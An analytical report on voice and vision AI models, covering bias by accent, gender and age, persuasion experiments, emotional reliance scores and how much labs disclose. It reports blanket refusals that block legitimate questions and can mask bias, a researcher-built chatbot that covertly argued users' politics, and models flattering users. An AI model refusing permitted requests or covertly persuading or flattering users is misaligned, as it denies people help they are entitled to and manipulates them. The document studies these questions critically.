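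The models often failed at the identity check because they misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out. A single wrong letter can stop the task, whereas a model can miss a word in a quiz question and still choose the right answer. OpenAI's four tests for GPT-4o would therefore probably have missed this kind of failure.

Broad labels such as "American" can also hide gaps in accuracy. In research by Li-Fang Lai and colleagues, speech recognition software identified vowels less accurately for speakers from eastern Tennessee than for speakers from central Pennsylvania (Linguistic Society of America, *Meet the Authors*, 2026). A regional shift in vowel pronunciation caused half of the errors with the Tennessee speakers. The software still made these errors with speakers who described adjusting or suppressing their speech, so advising users to speak more carefully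 may not help much.

### Conclusions that a voice or photograph can't support

GPT-4o is supposed to refuse to make ungrounded inferences about a speaker, such as their politics or eye colour, and to hedge when it identifies sensitive traits, such as an accent. OpenAI reported that an early version followed these rules 60% of the time and the released version 84%.

That single score combines two different kinds of failure. If half of the test questions were about accents and similar traits, GPT-4o could have scored 0.84 by refusing every ungrounded inference and mishandling 32% of the accent questions. It could also have handled every accent question correctly and failed to refuse 32% of the ungrounded inferences. The second result would be much worse, since a needless refusal to describe an accent is only a nuisance.

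For images, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences, such as "What is this person's personality type?" Only half of the refusals were in the short style OpenAI wanted, up from 7.5% before extra training.

GPT-4V could still recognise traits that OpenAI had trained it not to discuss. In OpenAI's accuracy test on public photo collections, it recognised race, gender and age about equally well. The refusals therefore control what the model says when someone asks about a trait, but don't stop it from using that trait to answer a different question.

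### Bias in answers to other questions

When red teamers gave an early version of GPT-4V a picture of a woman and asked it to advise her, it concentrated on body weight and body positivity. They hadn't asked about her body, so a rule against answering questions about people's bodies would not have prevented this. OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse more requests about people.

*VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared direct questions with ordinary tasks. The researchers collected 700 photographs, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. GPT-4o refused to answer all of the multiple-choice questions about the person's income, education, politics or religion, GPT-4V refused 99.7% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro 98.8%. The researchers counted refusals as unbiased.

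They then asked the models to describe the same photographs, and the descriptions showed stereotypes. Across the models, "doctor" was used mostly for men and "nurse" mostly for women, even though the collection had equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses. The models also mentioned beards more often for men and hijabs more often for women, which is less worrying because these were presumably in the pictures.

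In another task, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini completed forms about invented people and tended to assume, for example, that Asian people were Buddhist. The researchers' sample prompt invited the model to guess. The results are good evidence that the models have learned stereotypes, but the forms contained no photographs, so we can't tell whether seeing a face triggers those stereotypes.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a voice by keeping the words the same. A team led by the University of Washington asked four models, including OpenAI's GPT-Audio 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mark job interviews, presentations and language tests on a seven-point scale. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the models gave American and British speakers higher marks than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. The models' comments repeatedly described the Chinese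 and Nigerian speakers as unclear or hard to understand. Yet *最新研究：頂尖語音 AI 模型評分存偏見 美英口音最高分* (何, 2026) reports that the same models transcribed their speech accurately. Pronunciation might reasonably affect the mark in a language test, but it's much harder to justify marking down a job applicant as unintelligible when the model transcribed their speech accurately.

A model can also treat people unequally by giving some of them worse advice. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) asked three models the same questions in cloned voices with six accents and collected 2,880 answers. A separate language model rated the answers without information about who had asked. Answers to the Eastern European woman's voice averaged 3.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.62 for the southern British woman's voice. The answers were about equally polite for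 all voices, but the less helpful ones were shorter and more generic.

This evidence is only suggestive. The overall effect of accent on these ratings was not statistically significant. Eighteen human judges did find the answers to speakers with Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than the answers to speakers with American accents. But the study had only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so the gap could be due to the particular speakers.

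The three models named speakers' accents correctly 19.4% of the time, barely better than the 16.7% expected from guessing. A lab that tested only whether its model would name a speaker's accent would have found almost no cause for concern.

Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, found a similar pattern with age. They had six models decide whether to recommend surgery in 170 medical cases, using 36 synthetic voices. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had the largest gap, recommending surgery in 85.3% of cases with young voices and 73.5% with old ones. Half of the models also treated male and female voices differently, by 1.9 to 8 percentage points. Those gender gaps disappeared when the researchers told the models to identify the illness before deciding, but most models still showed an age gap.

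With those instructions, the audio version of GPT-4o mini recommended surgery in 8.4% of cases with young voices and 5.4% with old ones. It scored 0% at identifying a speaker's age or gender. Guessing should score higher, so the model was probably refusing to answer. If so, it declined to state the speaker's age but still gave different advice to young and old voices. The older voices were also slightly harder for software to transcribe, which may account for part of the difference.

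### Why the studies disagree

The amount of bias a study finds depends heavily on the task. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, played 12 models recordings of real people reading identical text, and measured how much the models' answers shifted between groups. For men and women, their score works out as:

score = 100 × ½ × the sum of |share of answers for women − share for men|

For example, if a model suggested yoga to 60% of women and 40% of men, and hiking to everybody else, the score would be 100 × ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 20. The 12 models scored an average of 14 for suggesting hobbies but only 2 for reviewing job candidates.

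The highest score was 46, for the model DeSTA2.5-Audio when it suggested hobbies. Lin and colleagues took this to mean that the answers for the two groups barely overlapped, but by their formula 54% of the answers did. Their prompt also told the models to use clues from the audio, which may have led them to rely on the speaker's gender.

The low score for job candidates isn't very reassuring. Most models rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay, so there was little room for a difference to show. The accent tests also compared non-native speakers only with each other, so they could not have detected a preference for American or British speakers like the one the University of Washington team found.

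The same model can look fair on one test and biased on another. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a spoken version of a question-answering test for stereotypes, Qwen2-Audio's bias scores hardly changed with the speaker's gender or accent. In the story-writing task in *VIBE*, it had a gender score of 38, the highest of the 12 models. A lab that publishes one fairness score for a voice model therefore tells readers little about the tasks it didn't test.

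Converting speech to text first would remove the sound of a speaker's voice, but not their dialect words or grammar. Language models can associate written English dialects with different stereotypes too, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026).

### Should models refuse to discuss traits?

Users lose very little when a model refuses to make ungrounded inferences, because it has no correct answer to give. A photograph doesn't show whether somebody is honest, so any answer would be a guess and quite possibly a stereotype. The model also can't distinguish an idly curious user from a landlord choosing between tenants. A blanket rule protects people in both cases and is relatively easy to train and test.

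The rule has greater drawbacks when it covers things people can see or hear. An actor may want to know whether her Scottish accent is convincing. A museum volunteer may need the approximate ages of people in old photographs, and a researcher may want to check whether a company's advertisements show only white people. OpenAI gives "what job does she have?" as an example of an ungrounded inference, but the question is reasonable if the woman is wearing a firefighter's uniform. The rule probably disadvantages blind users, such as Be My Eyes' testers, the most.

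OpenAI called GPT-4V's refusals "a conservative approach" and hoped the model might later answer questions about people in low-risk contexts. It left open whether models should infer gender, race or emotions from images. Hedged answers, like those OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to give about accents, seem a better compromise for traits that can be inferred from real evidence. For intelligence or criminality, a refusal still seems right.

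Refusals can also make bias harder to detect. Under Huang and colleagues' scoring, a model that refused every direct question would appear completely unbiased. Lin and colleagues found that refusal rates differed little by gender or accent, but the content of the answers often differed. To find such differences, a lab has to ask for the same help in different voices, or with different faces, and compare the answers. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's quiz scores and refusals across voices, but the card includes no such comparison for tasks such as assessing a job interview or giving personal advice.

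## Is a speaking model more persuasive than text or a person?

OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4o's voice changed people's political opinions less than human speakers did. Text models have since out-argued champion debaters. It is unclear whether models could do the same aloud, because nobody seems to have run a large experiment in which one model makes the same case in speech and in writing.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o

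OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races and measured shifts in their hypothetical party preferences. A race counted as safe if three forecasters (the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball) all rated it "likely", "solid" or "safe" for one party. OpenAI didn't explain why it chose these states, but it presumably wanted to avoid influencing a close election.

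OpenAI compared GPT-4o with a human speaker in two formats: some participants listened to an audio clip, and others had a spoken conversation of several turns. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for AI conversations and -0.72% for AI clips, so the clips' listeners had moved slightly away from the position they heard, probably by chance. After this second survey, OpenAI played participants clips supporting the opposite side to limit any lasting influence.

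It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the effect lasted, because OpenAI didn't give the size of the original shifts. If a human conversation moved opinions by 10 points, an AI conversation moved them by 6.5, and nearly all of that had disappeared a week later. If a human conversation moved them by only 1.5 points, an AI conversation moved them by about 1 point, and most of that remained a week later.

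OpenAI gave no margins of error either. If a human conversation shifted opinions by 4 points and an AI conversation by 2.6, each give or take 2 points, the ratio would be 65%, but chance could easily explain the gap. So the experiment is better evidence that GPT-4o's voice had no large advantage over people than that it was a third less persuasive.

### Why voice was "low" and text was "medium"

OpenAI set its risk thresholds before the study. Its safety framework at the time defined "medium" risk as roughly the persuasiveness of typical human writing, such as a news article. GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than the human speakers in both formats, so OpenAI rated its risk "low".

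To test text, OpenAI compared articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they beat the human articles in three of twelve cases, and OpenAI concluded that text "marginally" reached medium risk. If the two were equally persuasive, each would win about six of the twelve by chance, so three wins are not impressive unless OpenAI counted only clear victories, and it didn't specify whether it did.

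The two ratings don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in text than in speech. The text study measured opinions on selected political topics, while the voice study measured party preference, which is probably harder to shift. The studies also used different human comparisons, and a chatbot that is more persuasive than a printed article might still be less persuasive than a person who can listen and reply.

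### What the experiment left out

Each participant heard one clip or had one conversation, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when somebody talks to the same assistant every day. OpenAI didn't mention giving the model personal information about listeners, whereas a fraudster might know a victim's bank and the names of her children. OpenAI also didn't report whether it told GPT-4o to speak emotively, the situation that had worried its red teamers.

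A more basic limitation is that changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and found that their effects on attitudes did not predict their effects on behaviour. In its second experiment, the conversations from which people felt they had learned more also tended to change attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not tend to change behaviour more (-0.16). A model's low score on party preference is therefore weak evidence of whether it could talk someone into transferring money.

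### Text models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it in a typed conversation, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

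The best human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research. After they lost, 43 came back for coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

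| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters were about twice as persuasive as ordinary people. OpenAI didn't describe the human speakers in its voice study, so its result is hard to interpret. A model with 65% of a champion debater's effect would be more persuasive than most people, but one with 65% of an ordinary person's effect would be a rather poor persuader.

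GPT-4o was one of the models in these experiments, so newer models can't fully explain why AI did so much better than in OpenAI's text study. The instructions may have helped, since Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders also had to type their replies live, while OpenAI used finished articles.

AI also did better than people when money was involved. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The sums are small, but getting someone to give money is closer to a fraudster's goal than changing their opinion.

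Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Would AI keep its advantage in speech?

The AI's lead in these experiments seems to have come largely from how fast it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

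A spoken conversation imposes a similar limit. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes nearly two minutes to say, and many listeners would presumably interrupt. This limit favors human persuaders, because they can say 54 words in about 22 seconds. That may help explain why people beat GPT-4o in OpenAI's voice experiment.

Even so, the slowed-down AI matched the coached debaters. If that result carries over to speech, a current voice model could be more persuasive than most people. Hackenburg and colleagues do not assume that it does. They note that rapport may help people more in speech or face to face, although they cite research finding only small gains from using video instead of text in political messages.

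Speech could make false claims harder to catch, since a listener can't scroll back to check a figure. Study participants were bad at noticing them even in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes an earlier experiment in which the most persuasive arguments were packed with facts and evidence, but tended to be less accurate the more information they contained.

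### Experiments with spoken conversations

Two recent studies show that AI can change people's opinions through speech, but neither can show whether speech is more persuasive than text. In the larger study, *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most participants then talked to GPT-4o about it for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views.

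The researchers told the model to maintain one position, the opposite position or neither, but never to persuade anyone. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite one. With no assigned position, the model still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A lab that tests only deliberate persuasion would miss this influence.

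Asking users whether they found the model convincing wouldn't reveal it either. Participants rated all three versions as about equally persuasive, even though the versions had different effects. They gave higher ratings when the model flattered them or avoided challenging them, but this behaviour wasn't associated with any change in their opinions.

The study had no text version and no human persuaders. It also used a separate program to read GPT-4o's words aloud, so it couldn't test whether a speech-to-speech model is more persuasive because it controls its own tone.

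Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5's persuasiveness in both text and audio in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. GPT-5 argued against participants' views on topics such as whether social media makes people stupid, and it changed opinions significantly in both formats compared with a control conversation. But the main text group had only 32 people and the audio group 24. Even a direct comparison between groups that small would probably miss any difference smaller than three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is a large effect. The audio group could also read a transcript during the conversation, so the study didn't test speech alone.

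Marketing researchers have compared voice and text assistants more directly, with mixed results. Those studies mostly concern products and brands, and the quality of the synthetic speech may affect the outcome.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Most researchers, including OpenAI and Hackenburg and colleagues, set up persuasive conversations that may never happen in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for ordinary tasks. The chatbot offered both text and a hands-free voice mode, but the main results don't separate the two.

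For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used a normal chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could have been due to chance.

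One reason was that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But more exposure didn't seem to help much. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet their opinions moved no further.

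Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that secretly pushed its opinions through a voice assistant might therefore lose customers without changing many minds.

This is reassuring about influence through passing remarks, but much less so about calls made to persuade. A fraudster who phones a pensioner, or a campaign that uses a voice model to call voters, can choose the subject and keep returning to it. Those calls are more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of passing remarks. Velez and colleagues also gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and no special training. In the experiment described by LSE, chatbots trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than those without such training.

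### How labs treat persuasion now

GPT-4o's borderline result for persuasive text made its overall risk rating "medium", because OpenAI used a model's highest rating in any category as its overall rating. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would address the risk through its Model Spec (the public description of how it wants its models to behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

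The change is defensible. The revised framework focuses on immediate or irreversible harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gradual shift in public opinion doesn't fit that description well, and results from Velez and colleagues suggest that covert persuasion by a chatbot is harder than many people feared.

But usage rules are a poor substitute for measurement. The 2024 experiment gave the public some evidence of how persuasive the model was, which a ban on political campaigning does not. The case for testing has grown stronger since OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk, because text models later beat elite debaters in a large experiment.

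The GPT-Live card has no equivalent of the 2024 experiment and no separate score for scams or manipulation. Scams may count towards the "illicit behaviour" score, but the card doesn't list what that category contains. A refusal score would also only measure whether the model agrees to help a fraudster, not how convincing it would be if it did. The GPT-4o results are a poor guide to GPT-Live, which can take its arguments from a more capable text model.

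Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Like the EU's Code of Practice, the threshold concerns large-scale manipulation.

A lab could test the effect of voice directly by having the same model argue the same positions aloud to one group and in writing to another. The usual formula for the size of such an experiment, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, is:

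people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,570

That difference is a little over a quarter of the effect that the open conversation had in the study by Velez and colleagues. The two groups would need about 3,140 people in total, fewer than OpenAI surveyed for GPT-4o in 2024.

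## Does a human-sounding voice make people depend on a model?

Researchers haven't shown that a voice makes people depend on a model more than text does. Heavy ChatGPT users tend to be lonelier and more dependent on it whether they speak or type, but it is unclear how much of this comes from their heavy use. Labs now score how well their models reply to users who are becoming attached, and GPT-Live-1 did worse than the model it replaced on one such test.

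### From testers' remarks to measurements

In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI warned that a lifelike voice could lead people to attribute human qualities to the model (anthropomorphism) and to believe its false statements. The card's evidence that people became attached to the model was a few remarks by testers, such as the one about a "last day together". OpenAI didn't count these remarks or compare voice users with people who typed.

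OpenAI also speculated about effects on users' other relationships. Someone who gets company from a model may need less of it from people, which might help a lonely person but harm a healthy friendship. ChatGPT lets users interrupt whenever they like, which would be rude among people.

In March 2025, a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab produced *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which used 25 automated classifiers to examine more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier prompted a language model with a question about a conversation, such as whether the assistant had called the user "honey" or "sweetie". Five classifiers covered broad themes, including loneliness and dependence. The other 20 checked for specific signs and ran only if a relevant broad classifier had found something. No human read the conversations.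 The classifiers worked from transcripts, so they would have missed vocal cues such as a trembling voice.

In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers detected signs of emotion 3 to 10 times as often in speech as in text. But conversations in the older voice mode, which chained separate models together, triggered the classifiers slightly more often than those in Advanced Voice Mode. We would expect the opposite if a more lifelike voice drew out more emotion, although Advanced Voice Mode was new and users may not have been used to it yet.

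Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users, meaning anyone among the top 1,000 senders of Advanced Voice Mode messages on any day of the study. Among about 6,000 of them who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of conversations. Over time, most users' rates stayed level or fell, but some people's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something else in those people's lives, such as a divorce, caused the increase.

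In a voluntary survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely than other voice users to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Most people in both groups did not consider it a friend. Because ChatGPT has so many users, such attachment can still involve many people. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users objected under the hashtag #keep4o, though their protest doesn't show whether voice was a reason.

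### The four-week trial

People choose whether to type or talk, so usage data can't show how a voice affects them. To measure that effect, the researchers ran a randomised trial. They recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant one of three versions: text only, a voice with a distant, professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging manner than ChatGPT's default. They also assigned some people personal topics and others practical ones, and let the rest choose their own.

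The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. They first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so their before-and-after comparisons leave out any change during that week.

On average, participants ended the month less lonely but less sociable. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change.

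The first analysis seemed to favour voice in small doses. According to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), voice went with better well-being than text when people used it briefly, and with worse outcomes when they used it for long periods every day. A statistical model can produce this pattern if it lets the effect of voice vary with time:

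difference between voice and text = difference at minimal use + (change per extra minute × extra minutes)

Voice users can fare better than text users at first but worse later. With longer use, people who had the neutral voice socialised less than text users and reported more problematic use.

The researchers assigned the voices at random but let participants decide how long to talk. Suppose an engaging voice leads people to talk for 20 minutes a day instead of 5, and the extra time makes them more dependent. An analysis that compares only people who talked for equally long would make the voice look harmless, because it would exclude the effect of the extra time. One hint that this could matter is that, among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the largest group had the engaging voice and no set topic.

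In a revised and more cautious account of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect of either the version or the type of conversation on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse regardless of which version they had. The trial is therefore poor evidence that a few minutes of voice a day is good for people.

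The trial could also have missed a modest effect. With about 327 people per version, the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting was roughly:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower this figure somewhat. But a small minority can be harmed without much change in the average. If a voice raised dependence by two standard deviations in 1 user out of 100 and didn't affect the others, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. With 150 million weekly users, 1.5 million people would be affected.

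### Does heavy use cause dependence?

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is more consistent than any effect of voice, but it isn't very strong. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of -0.22 between time spent using ChatGPT and change in social contact, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change between people. Causation could also run the other way. Participants who had less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they couldn't account for everything that happened during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have seen fewer people and talked to ChatGPT more.

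The trial helps explain why real-world voice conversations contain so much more emotion than text ones. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not show clearly more emotional signs than text users. The text model expressed more warmth and similar cues than either voice. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. That seems the best reading of the evidence, and it means a voice product may attract vulnerable users even if the voice itself has no effect on them.

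Phang and colleagues acknowledged that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes to appear. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so the trial mostly captured their first month with it. Longer studies are feasible, since Velez and colleagues' experiment on political opinions ran for eight weeks.

### How reliance became a score

OpenAI began publishing emotional reliance scores in October 2025, in its addendum to the GPT-5 system card. A language model grades the replies, and a reply fails if it breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to it, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment.

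If a man tells ChatGPT that he has stopped seeing his friends because it understands him better, a reply agreeing that he doesn't need them would presumably fail, and a kind reply encouraging him to call one would pass. It is harder to guess how "I've missed our chats too" would be graded, because the addendum doesn't give the grading rules. With voice models, a grader that reads only transcripts would also miss an overly tender tone.

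The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976, so failures fell from 49% to 2%. As with the mental health test, OpenAI had started from its models' failures, which made a large improvement likely. For the whole update, which also covered other kinds of distress, it reported a smaller reduction in inadequate replies, of 65% to 80%. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.1 card that it had added emotional reliance to its standard tests before release.

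### GPT-Live's lower score

For GPT-Live, OpenAI ran one reliance test on prompts from real voice conversations and another on synthetic ones.

| Model | Production prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| GPT-Live-1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Advanced Voice Mode mini | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 0.78 | 0.89 |

On production prompts, GPT-Live-1 failed 18% of the time, compared with 12% for its predecessor. This was the only category in which the new model did worse. The result is more troubling because OpenAI's choice of prompts should have favoured the new model.

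OpenAI called the fall "slight" and not statistically significant, but didn't give the number of prompts. Readers can work out roughly how small the test must have been for that to be true. If each model answered its own separate set of *n* prompts, the fall is significant at the usual 5% level when:

0.88 − 0.82 > 1.96 × √((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) ÷ *n*)

Solving for *n* shows that a fall of this size would be significant with more than about 270 prompts per model. Because OpenAI rounded its scores, the true cut-off could be from about 200 to 390. The next table shows what smaller tests could rule out.

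| Prompts per model | Range of true changes compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | From a fall of 16 points to a rise of 4 |
| 200 | From a fall of 13 points to a rise of 1 |
| 270 | From a fall of 12 points to no change |

OpenAI's statement may well be correct, but it is weak reassurance because the test was too small to rule out that GPT-Live-1 fails on hard conversations about twice as often as its predecessor.

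If both models answered the same prompts, which seems likely, the calculation changes and depends on how often one model passed a prompt that the other failed. If GPT-Live-1 failed every prompt that Advanced Voice Mode failed, plus some more, the fall would be statistically significant with roughly 65 prompts. If the two models never failed the same prompt, it would take about 320. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of prompts and how many each model failed that the other passed.

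The rise on synthetic prompts, from 0.72 to 0.91, is much harder to attribute to chance, since a few dozen prompts per model would make it statistically significant. GPT-Live-1 probably got better at recognising clear-cut cases. Real attachment is seldom so obvious, and may show only in how someone's tenth conversation of the week differs from their first.

OpenAI also wanted GPT-Live to be pleasant to talk to and to converse smoothly. It had people compare the model with Advanced Voice Mode on these qualities, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live. There is no evidence that this caused the lower reliance score, but making a model more appealing can conflict with reducing reliance on it. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that AI companies are trying to reduce dependence while building products people feel they can't live without. It also described research in which people rated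 chatbots higher when the chatbots endorsed their behaviour, and said they were more likely to return to those chatbots for advice.

GPT-Live-1.1 could do better or worse than these July models. The GPT-Live card also has no tests like those with "representative prompts" that OpenAI lists in its GPT-5.5 card, so it doesn't show how the models handle more typical conversations about attachment.

### Good replies and dependent users

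A reliance score measures what the model says, but the harm happens to a person over months. A woman could talk to ChatGPT for four hours every evening and hear only replies that pass the test, including regular suggestions that she call her sister. A lonely man could enjoy one overly affectionate reply that fails the test and still go out to meet his friends.

The trial gives some reason to doubt that the two are closely linked. The engaging voice expressed more warmth than the neutral one, but participants didn't respond with clearly more emotion, and they didn't end up worse off. In the first analysis, practical conversations tended to increase dependence more than personal ones, especially with heavy use. A test for inappropriate affection would flag little in a month of advice on household budgets, even if the user became dependent. This is only a possibility, because the revised analysis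 found no significant effect of conversation type. Researchers could check it by following users whose conversations score well on such a test and users whose conversations score badly.

Any such study should also look for benefits, because some people seem to find comfort in these systems. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, both heavy users and other voice users said that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. PsyPost reported on a study in which talking to Replika, a chatbot marketed as a friend who always listens, eased loneliness, but that study was about a companion product and didn't isolate the effect of a voice.

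A warm voice may also suit some of the people one might worry about most. Participants who began the trial with high dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. People with extreme scores tend to move back towards the average, but that should happen in both groups, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. The finding comes from one subgroup in the first analysis and needs repeating. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a colder voice would be safer, particularly since the neutral voice was the one whose heavy users did worse than people who typed.

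## How much do labs disclose in practice?

AI developers disclose most about harmful content, such as hateful or violent replies, and much less about bias or privacy. OpenAI's voice disclosures have moved in a similar direction. In 2024 it published figures for speaker identification, accents and persuasion, but in July 2026 it published none of these for GPT-Live, though it added scores for emotional reliance.

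### What developers report with a new model

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scored each from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

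A report scored 0 on a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. On this scale, OpenAI's statement that red teamers covered speaker identification in GPT-Live would probably get a 1. The refusal score of 0.98 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o would probably get a 2, since OpenAI didn't give the number of prompts.

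The scores measure how much developers disclosed, not the quality of their tests. The seven topics also leave out impersonation, persuasion and emotional reliance. "Privacy" covers only leaks of personal data, such as details the model memorised in training, so a developer could get a perfect score without disclosing whether its model recognises faces.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The method probably accounts for part of this gap. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for work on each topic, so a paper on bias naturally covered it in detail, but they counted a developer's report even if it never mentioned the topic.

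They also published average scores for each quarter. The table below combines these into years, giving every model equal weight.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Privacy | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
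| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Reporting on the environment fell the most, and reporting on bias fell by about two-fifths. Reporting on privacy was low throughout. Only 15 of the 186 reports covered working conditions, which the table omits.

Bias reporting declined unevenly. The average was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in that third quarter, so the average depends heavily on which companies released them. Following a single company over time gives better evidence. Meta published detailed bias results with its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vague remarks with its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

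### Which companies disclose more?

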